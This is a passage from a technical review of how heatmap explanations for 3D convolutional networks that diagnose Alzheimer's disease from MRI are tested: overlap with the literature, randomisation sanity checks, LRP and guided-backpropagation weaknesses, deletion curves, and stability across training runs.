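In *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer's disease detection from structural MRIs*, Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022) trained a 3D network on 1,939 ADNI scans to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's dementia. They tested it on 297 scans from 90 other people. The area under the ROC curve (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) was 89 for dementia against the rest, but only 63 for mild cognitive impairment.

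They made sensitivity maps for each class and used software to outline the regions in each person's own scan, which reduces the mismatch between atlas and patient. A region's score was the fraction of its voxels with a gradient magnitude above 0.001, the level they observed in the empty background. Because the score is a fraction, larger regions have no direct advantage. Both hippocampi and both entorhinal cortices were among the 11 highest-scoring regions, which supports a medial temporal focus better than Rieke and colleagues' sums do.

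However, the score ignores how far a voxel exceeds the threshold. A region scores 100% whether every gradient in it is 0.002 or 0.02. This matters because Liu and colleagues also conclude that the network uses a much wider range of regions than a conventional classifier. That classifier used 138 measurements of volume and thickness, and the left hippocampus was about ten times as important to it as any other region. The two importance measures are not comparable, because if more than a tenth of the voxels in one region pass the threshold, no other region can score ten times as high, however much the network depends on that other region.

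The fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space between the brainstem and the cerebellum, also ranked high, although it had not stood out in an earlier study of regional volumes. The fusiform and temporal gyri, which ranked highest in Rieke and colleagues' study, did not stand out here. Both groups nevertheless conclude that their networks rely on regions known from the disease. Liu and colleagues also list the inferior lateral ventricles among the highlighted regions that match earlier work, but according to their methods section, they excluded those ventricles from the scoring as too small.

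### Overlap with 77 earlier studies

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, measured how well heatmaps agree with the literature. They trained five 3D network designs on ADNI scans from 250 patients and 252 controls, and the best reached 87.25% accuracy. They compared its heatmaps with a meta-analysis of 773 affected locations from 77 studies. According to the journal article on this work, *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease* (2023), the studies used voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of tissue at each voxel between groups. The article describes the meta-analysis as independent of ADNI, which rules out circularity from shared data.

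To measure overlap, each map has to mark every voxel as either highlighted or not. If *A* is the set of voxels highlighted in the heatmap and *B* the set in the meta-analysis, the Dice score is

Dice = 2 · |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. The best scores were 0.55 for integrated gradients, 0.54 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.502 for LRP. Activation patterns from a linear support vector machine, a simpler classifier, scored 0.363. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps overlap well with the meta-analysis and that deep networks can learn more meaningful features than linear models.

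Whether 0.55 is a good score depends on how much of the brain the reference map covers. A useless heatmap that highlighted every voxel would score 0.46 if the reference covered 30% of the volume, and 0.55 if it covered 38%. The linear model scored lower, which suggests that high overlap is not automatic, but a comparison with untrained networks would be more informative. The published scores are each method's best, so a typical heatmap would probably agree less with the reference map.

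Wang and colleagues call the meta-analysis "ground truth". It is a good reference for where patients' brains differ from those of controls, but it doesn't show what the network used. If a network classified patients from the hippocampi alone, a faithful heatmap might cover 1% of the brain, all of it inside a reference that covers 30%. That heatmap's Dice score would be 0.06, much worse than the score of the heatmap that highlights everything.

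Guided Grad-CAM scored within 0.01 of integrated gradients, although it can produce convincing maps from a network with randomised weights. A heatmap may therefore overlap strongly with the regions reported in the literature without closely reflecting what the network has learned.

### The argument from plausibility

Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning behind such comparisons in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*. The imaging signs of multiple sclerosis are well established, so researchers can validate a network by checking whether its heatmaps highlight them. Eitel and colleagues first trained a 3D network on 921 ADNI scans and then adapted it to separate 76 patients from 71 controls. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and controls) of 87% on held-out participants.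 The LRP maps highlighted individual lesions, as well as areas such as the thalamus, which shrinks in multiple sclerosis.

Multiple sclerosis suits this argument better than Alzheimer's disease. Its lesions are distinct spots whose locations vary between patients, so a heatmap that always highlighted the same anatomy would miss many of them. But the lesions are bright on the type of scan the study used, so a method that responds to bright edges would highlight them regardless of what the network had learned. The evidence from the thalamus is weaker because the patients were on average five years older than the controls, and the network may have used signs of age.

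A plausible heatmap is stronger evidence of faithfulness when unfaithful heatmaps rarely look the same. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of faithful heatmaps and 60% of unfaithful ones highlight the temporal lobe, and that a researcher starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely. Seeing a temporal focus then raises the probability that the heatmap is faithful from 50% to only 57%. If just 5% of unfaithful heatmaps had a temporal focus, the probability would rise to 94%. Based on the size calculation, the first case is probably closer to the truth when researchers rank regions by sum.

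The argument is also partly circular. Much of what is known about atrophy in Alzheimer's disease comes from comparing MRI scans of patients and controls, and the networks learn from the same comparison. A heatmap method that highlighted shrunken tissue wherever it occurred would therefore agree with the literature, even if the network used only one of the affected regions.

Researchers may also choose a method or its settings because the results look right. Böhle and colleagues found that the correlation with hippocampal volume weakened from −0.56 at β = 0 to −0.36 at β = 1, and took this as support for low β. That may be a sensible way to choose β, but the same correlation cannot then count as independent evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

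Researchers rarely count unexpected regions against a heatmap. Böhle and colleagues suggest that such regions could reveal unknown signs of the disease, and Eitel and colleagues also hope to learn something new about the disease from heatmaps. They may be right, but if familiar regions count as confirmation and unfamiliar ones as discoveries, no result can show that a heatmap is wrong. Researchers could test heatmaps more strictly by naming the regions in advance. For example, they could predict that density will be well above the brain's average in the hippocampus but not in Crus I.

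Agreement among many studies can also be misleading. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that studies of Alzheimer's classification consistently identified the hippocampi and other temporal structures. But the two studies in its table on backpropagation-based methods each used 344 ADNI participants, the same number as Rieke and colleagues, and probably the same people. If they used the same scans, their similar results only weakly confirm one another.

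Comparing a heatmap with the literature is still useful for catching gross errors, such as a misaligned atlas or a heatmap concentrated in the empty background. It can also suggest which regions to test directly.

### What group averages hide

Rieke and colleagues found that some patients had strong relevance in the temporal lobe, while in others more of it lay in the rest of the cortex. Böhle and colleagues show two patients whom the network classified as having Alzheimer's disease with a score above 0.9. In one, the relevance was concentrated in temporal areas such as the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and amygdala. In the other, it lay mostly in frontal areas and the superior temporal gyrus. They chose these two because their regional densities differed most among the confident cases, so the contrast is larger than usual. Still, if the second patient's heatmap is faithful, it would be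 wrong to report that "the network focuses on the medial temporal lobe" for that patient.

An average map can also show a pattern that no patient has. If half the patients have all their relevance in the temporal lobe and the other half have all of it in the frontal lobe, the average map shows equal relevance in both.

Patients with high total relevance also have more influence on the average heatmap. Suppose one patient's heatmap has a total relevance of 10, with 80% of it in the temporal lobe, and nine others have a total of 1 each, with 20% in the temporal lobe. In the average heatmap, the temporal lobe has (8 + 9 × 0.2) / 19 = 52% of the relevance. Averaging the ten patients' percentages instead gives 26%. The 52% figure suggests a temporal focus that nine of the ten patients do not have.

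Böhle and colleagues suggest that the differences between patients may reflect subtypes of Alzheimer's disease, which damage different areas first. The differences could also be peculiar to one trained network. Researchers could test this by retraining the network and checking whether each patient's heatmap keeps the same pattern. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a study that compared regional rankings across training runs and found them most similar for LRP. However, similar group rankings do not guarantee that individual patients' heatmaps are stable.

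## Tests without a known answer: randomised networks and deleted voxels

A heatmap can match the anatomy of a disease even if the method would highlight the same structures for any network. Researchers can check for this by altering the network and seeing whether the heatmap changes. Another test, which also needs no ground truth, is to keep the network as it is, delete the highest-scoring voxels and see whether the output falls.

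### Destroying what the network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that alter the network. The model randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap for the same image. It starts with the output layer and adds the next layer down at each step until no trained weights are left. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest as trained. Once the output layer is random, the predictions are meaningless, so a heatmap that explained the trained network's prediction should look different.

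The data randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues shuffles the labels before training. In a brain study, each scan would get a random diagnosis. A large network can memorise the training scans and their labels, but it cannot learn the signs of a disease from them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, while accuracy on new images stayed at chance. If a heatmap highlights the hippocampus as strongly in this network as in a properly trained one, the highlighting cannot explain how the properly trained network recognises Alzheimer's disease. The test requires an extra training run, whereas randomising weights requires no training.

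One of their networks was Inception v3, a photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps in several ways:

- Rank correlation puts the pixels of each map in order of score and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values.
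- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two maps.
- A third measure compares the strength and direction of edges.

To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise. All the values were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which heatmaps changed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the model randomisation test because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomised. With shuffled labels, the guided maps changed but still covered most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a viewer.

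Adebayo and colleagues also give a medical example, a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The guided maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were "virtually indistinguishable", and a radiologist could have found either convincing.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that part of the original result came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the guided maps identical even when early layers were random. The main conclusion still holds, because the guided map in Sixt and colleagues' tests did not change when they randomised the last layer. That layer turns the network's features into a prediction, so a map that does not depend on it cannot explain the prediction.

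For Input × Gradient and integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. In the heatmap for one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, which stays the same when the network is randomised. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, its structure was still visible.

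"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the methods that failed to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Convolution can produce edges even with random weights. In a network with one convolutional layer whose outputs are added up, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform area the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it. In a brain scan, the border between the hippocampus and the surrounding fluid could therefore stand out before the network had learned anything.

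### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They proved that, with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately a copy of the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

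Their argument also applies to a small cube of a brain scan with tissue on one side and fluid on the other. A random filter activates its ReLU only if its weights happen to match the cube, so the active filters have, on average, higher weights on the brighter voxels. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. In a random network about half of these signals are negative, so in the plain gradient the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, which prevents this cancellation. Each remaining filter matches the cube only loosely, but their average looks like the cube. The same happens at every position, so the heatmap reproduces the scan.

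The number of filters needed for an accurate copy depends on their size. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are enough when each filter has 27 weights. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter on a brain scan also has 27 weights, but the first layer of Rieke and colleagues' network has only 8 filters, so any copy it produced would probably be rougher. Small filters are essential to the effect. In experiments on a photograph of a cat, a convolutional network with 64 filters redrew the image better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

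Trained networks recover only part of the image, because their filters ignore some patterns. For example, first-layer filters usually respond to edges, so uniform areas disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues found that the units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, all send back nearly the same map, so the way later layers combine these units hardly matters. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the guided map looked almost the same.

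They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map barely did. Guided backpropagation might give similar maps for any two classes of brain, which may explain why Böhle and colleagues found similar guided maps for Alzheimer's patients and healthy people.

### LRP rules with the same weakness

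Sixt and colleagues found that many versions of LRP are also insensitive to the later layers, for a different reason. The z-plus rule (α = 1, β = 0) passes down only positive shares of relevance, and each layer mixes these shares. After enough layers, the result is nearly the same wherever the relevance started.

For example, suppose every layer has two units. The upper left unit always passes 70% of its relevance to the lower left unit and 30% to the lower right. The upper right unit passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The table shows how the relevance divides between left and right when all of it starts on one side.

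| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 61% / 39% | 52% / 48% |
| 4 | 57.5% / 42.5% | 56.7% / 43.3% |

After four layers, the two starting points give almost the same result. If "left" stood for evidence of Alzheimer's disease and "right" for evidence of health, the two heatmaps would look the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% to its own side and −50% to the other, the difference would double at every layer instead of shrinking.

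Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into the same pattern and changes only its scale. To measure this in real networks, they sent two random sets of relevance values back from a deep layer and compared the resulting patterns in earlier layers using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical patterns. With the z-plus rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network, about the depth of many 3D networks for brain scans.

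| LRP rule | Does the map lose information from later layers? |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 (same as Input × Gradient in ReLU networks) | No |
| z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | Yes, very quickly |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Less in VGG-16, still considerably in ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, αβ-rule in convolutional layers | Partly in VGG-16, yes in ResNet-50 |

Higher values of α and β prevent the loss but make the maps noisy. With the mixed rule in the last row, the later layers of VGG-16 can make whole areas of the map brighter or darker but cannot change the details within them.

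DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed for saturated networks, was the only modified backward pass to avoid the problem. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT lost information from later layers, as the other methods had. This is good evidence that DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it takes negative contributions into account.

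*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) complicates this explanation with a theory that attributes the behaviour of both guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule to an alignment between the map and the input. The paper found notable differences in VGG-16 between maps that started from strongly and weakly active units in the bottom layers. Changes to the weights can therefore still alter a map if they destroy the alignment.

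These findings matter for Alzheimer's research because Böhle and colleagues used β = 0 for most of their analysis. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this may not be a serious problem for Alzheimer's, since local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and it affects the whole brain. This argument is only partly convincing, because a map that does not depend on the later layers can show where the scan contains features that the early layers detect, but not which of those features the network used as evidence of disease.

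### Objections to the sanity checks

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Adebayo's group, reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis, though they examined only integrated gradients on handwritten digits.

The first was taking absolute values, which makes a map and its opposite look identical. The other was including the black background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Even two random sets of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero.

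When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as the network became random. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gave nearly the same correlation (0.42), so this result was not evidence that the method ignored the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responds to their concerns and also reports signed correlations. The remaining disagreement is mostly about display, because people look at pictures rather than correlations, and the outline of the image stays visible.

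Skull-stripped scans have the same problem. A brain of 1.5 litres fills only about a fifth of a 182 × 218 × 182 template with 1 mm voxels, so the share of background is about the same as in the digit images. If the background is zero, Input × Gradient scores it zero for every network. Researchers who test heatmaps on brain scans should therefore keep the signs and compare scores only inside the brain.

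Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In an image that contains only a digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. The random network's heatmap would then resemble the trained network's, even if the method had described both networks correctly.

They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, each image contained two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided maps from random networks highlighted both photographs, but those from the trained network highlighted only the relevant one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores. Because the trained network also differed from the random one in its early layers, the test shows that guided maps can depend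 on training, but not that they depend on the last layers, which Nie and colleagues dispute.

Brain scans are closer to the digits than to the paired photographs because every scan contains the same structures. Both trained and random networks may respond strongly to the border of the ventricles, so even a faithful method can be expected to produce somewhat similar heatmaps for them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make a broader case against ranking methods by this test. Several of them also helped to develop LRP, which does badly in it, but their main points are mathematical. One concerns SSIM, which includes the factor

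(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that produced only noise would therefore get the best possible score. Plain gradients are noisy, so noise may explain part of their success in the test.

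Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a voxel, no later layer can respond to it either, so the voxel should remain dark. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit through random weights, and one group is five times as active as the other. By their formula, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

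In residual networks, skip connections carry signals around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong. Researchers using 3D ResNets, which are common in brain imaging, should therefore check how much the output has changed before they expect a different map.

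They suggest comparing maps only at inputs to which the remaining trained layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both repairs are hard to define in general, and a version designed for one architecture may not suit another. They add that randomising from the bottom up may be more useful because it removes the strong early activations. For now, they recommend using the test only to establish whether the weights affect the heatmap at all.

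Passing the randomisation test therefore proves very little about a method's faithfulness. A method that assigned scores to voxels by an arbitrary formula based on the weights would pass without explaining anything. Plain gradients pass, yet they can be zero at a hippocampus whose atrophy produced the diagnosis. Grad-CAM also passes, but in some networks it highlights regions that lowered the output score. Failing is more informative, provided that randomisation changed the output and the similarity between heatmaps does not come from the background or from taking absolute values.

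### A sanity check on a 3D Alzheimer's network

*Understanding 3D Convolutional Neural Networks in Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, a master's thesis by Jiaojiao Wang (2020), applied these tests to brain scans. The data came from OASIS-2, a public collection of 373 scanning sessions from 150 people aged 60 to 96, and each scan measured 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. A network with six convolutional layers and global average pooling averaged 89.4% accuracy in tenfold cross-validation. Wang does not mention keeping each person's scans in the same fold, so this figure may be too high.

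Wang tested class activation mapping (CAM) and a mixture of LRP rules, with z-plus in the second and third convolutional layers, LRP-ε in the fourth and LRP-0 above that. For one patient, the LRP map looked unchanged when Wang randomised the top layer and then the top two, and began to change only when the third was randomised as well. Wang concluded that this version of LRP had failed.

The same LRP mixture passed the test on a 3D version of the handwritten digits. Wang suggests that the smaller images, 32 voxels wide, slowed the loss of information that Sixt and colleagues describe. But in Sixt and colleagues' theory, the loss depends on how many layers mix the relevance and how thoroughly, and the two networks also differed in this. The brain network pooled after each of its six convolutions, while the most complex digit network pooled only twice. The theory also doesn't fully explain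 the failure on the brain network, because LRP-0 in the top layers should have let some of the change through. Wang judged the maps by eye and may have missed small changes.

CAM passed, but the test was very easy. A CAM map is a sum of feature maps multiplied by the output layer's weights, and Wang randomised only those weights, so the map was almost certain to change. Randomising the convolutional layers as well would have tested the part of the method that is in doubt.

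The most revealing result in the thesis came from a smaller network with three convolutional layers, which Wang had not designed as a sanity check. Its accuracy was only 51.2%, about what guessing would achieve with two classes of similar size, so it had learned almost nothing about the disease. Its CAM maps still looked plausible. They highlighted parts of the cortex and ventricles, and Wang found them easier to interpret than the accurate network's maps, which highlighted empty corners of the scan.

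The empty corners probably come from CAM's low resolution. If each of the six pooling steps halves the maps along each axis, the final maps have only 2 × 2 × 2 cells, each covering an eighth of the scan.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests keep the trained network and change the scan. Researchers delete the highest-scoring voxels or cubes first, run the network again after each step and plot the class probability against the fraction deleted. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank scan and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a faithful heatmap should give a large area.

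The earlier network, for example, gives a 0.95 probability of Alzheimer's disease if either hippocampus shows atrophy, and 0.10 otherwise. The patient has atrophy in both, and deleting a region only removes its evidence. Three heatmaps rank four regions in different orders.

| Order of regions in the heatmap | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | Area under insertion curve (higher is better) |
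|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus, right hippocampus, ventricles, cerebellum | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Left hippocampus, ventricles, cerebellum, right hippocampus | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ventricles, cerebellum, left hippocampus, right hippocampus | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The first heatmap scores as correct on the deletion test, unlike on occlusion of single regions, because the deletion test removes both hippocampi before measuring the whole curve. But the second heatmap, which highlights one of the two regions, scores the same as the third, which ranks both last. The insertion test separates these two, but the second heatmap gets a perfect score. Reporting both tests is therefore more informative.

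Wang used a related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall in the output:

AOPC = [1/(*L* + 1)] · Σₖ [*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*ₖ)], for *k* = 0 to *L*

Here *x*₀ is the intact scan, *x*ₖ is the scan after *k* deletions, and *f* is the network's output. Higher values are better. Wang divided each brain scan into 64 cubes, each 32 voxels wide, and replaced 50 of them with random values, starting with the cube with the highest total score. The average over 30 scans was about 0.45 for the best LRP mixture and 0.3 for CAM.

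On this measure, the LRP map that had failed the sanity check did better than the CAM map that had passed. If CAM's maps had only eight cells, CAM was at a disadvantage because they held very little information for ranking 64 cubes. It is also unclear how good 0.45 is without the result for a random order, because replacing most of a brain with noise could lower the output in any order. With signed scores, CAM did better on the six-layer network than on the three-layer one by the end of the test, but with absolute values it did worse on the six-layer network.

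Binder and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in photographs. In each of 1,000 images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, Input × Gradient and integrated gradients, which is the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

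The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A heatmap that outlines the main object in a photograph will do well in a deletion test even if it does not depend on the last layer, since almost any classifier relies on that object. In a brain scan, removing the sharpest borders between tissue and fluid would probably also disrupt most networks' predictions. A good deletion score shows that the highlighted voxels matter to the output, but not that the method found them by examining this particular network.

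### How the replacement value changes the result

Every deletion test has to replace the deleted voxels with something, so it shares occlusion's problem with unrealistic inputs. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in breast MRI. They used 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. Their network had an accuracy of 57%. It was a transformer that processes a volume slice by slice, so the numbers may not carry over to 3D convolutional networks.

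They deleted patches in steps of 5% and compared four kinds of deletion. Three replaced each patch with a fixed brightness: a "black" or a "white" far outside the range of the real scans, or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random deletion order and for three of the seven methods tested. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others.

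| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with the other three replacements. A researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the heatmaps was much use. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor results with black patches to their extreme values, which disrupt the network wherever they appear.

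They also emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on what replaces the deleted voxels. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because their scores were very close and their confidence intervals overlapped. Their order also depended on how much of the curve was measured. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM did better in the full insertion test (0.637 against 0.621).

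Poolpol and colleagues also tested heatmaps that are not specific to one class. Maps of the transformer's last-layer attention, which are the same for every class, scored 0.407 in the deletion test with attention masking, where lower is better. That was well below the 0.512 for a random order and slightly better than HiResCAM. When the Grad-CAM maps were averaged over all three classes, using absolute gradients, their score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. A heatmap can therefore score well by highlighting generally important tissue, although class-specific information can improve the score considerably.

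Convolutional networks have no equivalent of attention masking, because a filter needs a number at every voxel. Researchers can instead replace deleted voxels with blurred patches or real tissue from another brain, and test the heatmap's deletion order against a random order with several replacements. If the heatmap beats the random order with only one replacement, the result may depend more on the replacement than on the heatmap.

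### Retraining after deletion

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network. Researchers compute a heatmap for every image, delete the highest-scoring fraction of pixels, and train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with blanks, a drop in accuracy probably means the deleted pixels held useful information. Sixt and colleagues report that both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random order in ROAR. The benchmark therefore does not distinguish methods that ignore later layers from those that respond to them.

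The amount of training required is a serious obstacle for 3D scans. Testing four heatmap methods at five levels of deletion, with five training runs each, would take 100 training runs. Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different network, which can use evidence that the original one ignored. If the original network relied only on the hippocampi, a faithful heatmap would lead researchers to delete them, but the new network could learn to recognise the disease from the ventricles and reach the same accuracy. ROAR would then wrongly count the heatmap as a failure.

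The deleted areas can also reveal the label. If a method highlights more of the temporal lobe in patients than in healthy people, the deleted areas will have different shapes in the two groups, and the new network can learn to diagnose the disease from those shapes. Accuracy would then stay high even if the deletion had removed every sign of atrophy. Deleting the same region from every scan would prevent this, but it would test the group's average heatmap rather than each patient's map.

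## Whether heatmaps agree across training runs and methods

Randomisation and deletion tests examine one trained network at a time. But heatmaps may change when researchers retrain the network on the same scans or apply a different heatmap method to the same network. Most published heatmaps come from a single training run, so readers need to know how much a second run would have changed them.

### Ten training runs of one network

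Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained the same 3D network ten times to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls. Like Rieke and colleagues, they used 969 ADNI scans from 344 people. Their network was also similar, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. Every run used the same settings and the same 60 test participants, so the runs differed only by chance. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.74% and ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%.

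Eitel and Ritter then made heatmaps of the test scans with Input × Gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion. The guided backpropagation maps, averaged over correctly classified patients, differed visibly between runs. They point to four runs that seem to highlight the hippocampus and three that do not. Three runs gave a lot of weight to the cerebellum. The other methods varied to a similar degree. When the maps were averaged over all ten runs, every method except occlusion highlighted the hippocampus. A researcher who trained this network only once could therefore have published a heatmap that did or did not highlight the hippocampus, with respectable accuracy in either case.

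Eitel and Ritter scaled each run's average map to a maximum of 1, then calculated the distance between maps (the square root of the summed squared differences). For patients, the distance was 2,241 for LRP, 2,930 for guided backpropagation, 3,102 for Input × Gradient and 25,553 for occlusion. These distances are a poor way to rank the methods, because they depend on how much of the volume is bright. For example, two sparse maps might each highlight 1% of the voxels and share none, while two broad maps each highlight 50% and share half of those. The distance between the broad maps would be five times as large, although they agree far better.

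Their second measure avoids this problem. They ranked atlas regions by sum, density and gain, and counted how many of the top ten any two runs shared.

| Method | Sum | Density | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Input × Gradient | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

The averages are probably slightly too high because they include each run's comparison with itself, which is always 100%. Ten runs form 45 different pairs, and no average over 45 pairs of top-ten lists comes to exactly 96.8%. An average over a full 10 × 10 grid, which includes the self-comparisons, can. All twelve figures are consistent with such a grid. Without the self-comparisons, the overlap would be 87.1% for LRP by density and 40.4% for Input × Gradient by gain.

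The high overlap by sum is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because sums favour large regions, and even heatmaps of pure noise would have the same leading regions in every run. Eitel and Ritter's leading regions by sum included the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum, both of which are large. Density is a better test, since noise would put the regions in a different order each time. By density, the basal forebrain, fourth ventricle, hippocampus and amygdala stood out, and between one and three of the ten leading regions typically changed from run to run. Gain was the least stable score for every method, and it was also the least stable in Böhle and colleagues' study.

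### Why some methods repeat better than others

Eitel and Ritter consider methods that give similar maps across training runs "highly preferable", a criterion that favours LRP and guided backpropagation. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object in their 2022 review that this criterion assumes the ten networks all used the same regions. If the networks used different regions, the most repeatable method could be failing to show those differences.

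The randomisation tests give a specific reason to doubt that agreement between training runs reflects what the networks learned. Guided maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's last layers, so they should also change little when a new training run gives those layers different weights. The review makes this connection for guided backpropagation, but it remains an inference because Eitel and Ritter did not compare their results with maps from untrained networks. If ten untrained networks also shared about 80% of their leading regions by density, the agreement between trained networks would not be evidence of what they had learned.

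The same explanation may apply to LRP, but that depends on the rule, which Eitel and Ritter do not name. They almost certainly did not use LRP-0 in every layer, because in a ReLU network that would give the same map as Input × Gradient, and the two methods' overlaps differ by 24 percentage points for the sum and 32 for the gain. Both had worked on the study by Böhle and colleagues, which mostly used the αβ-rule with β = 0. If they used that rule again, the LRP maps would have depended very little on the later layers, as Sixt and colleagues found for a network of the same depth.

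Insensitivity to the later layers cannot be the full explanation, because the guided maps did vary. The first layer of this network has only eight filters, and each run learns a different set. The guided maps may therefore differ because the early filters respond to different edges, even if the network's evidence for the disease is the same.

*Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared maps from networks with different starting weights. SmoothGrad maps were the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM maps were the least, at 0.29, although randomising the weights of photograph classifiers had barely changed Guided Grad-CAM's maps. One reason may be its Grad-CAM component, since Grad-CAM's consistency varied more than that of any other method.

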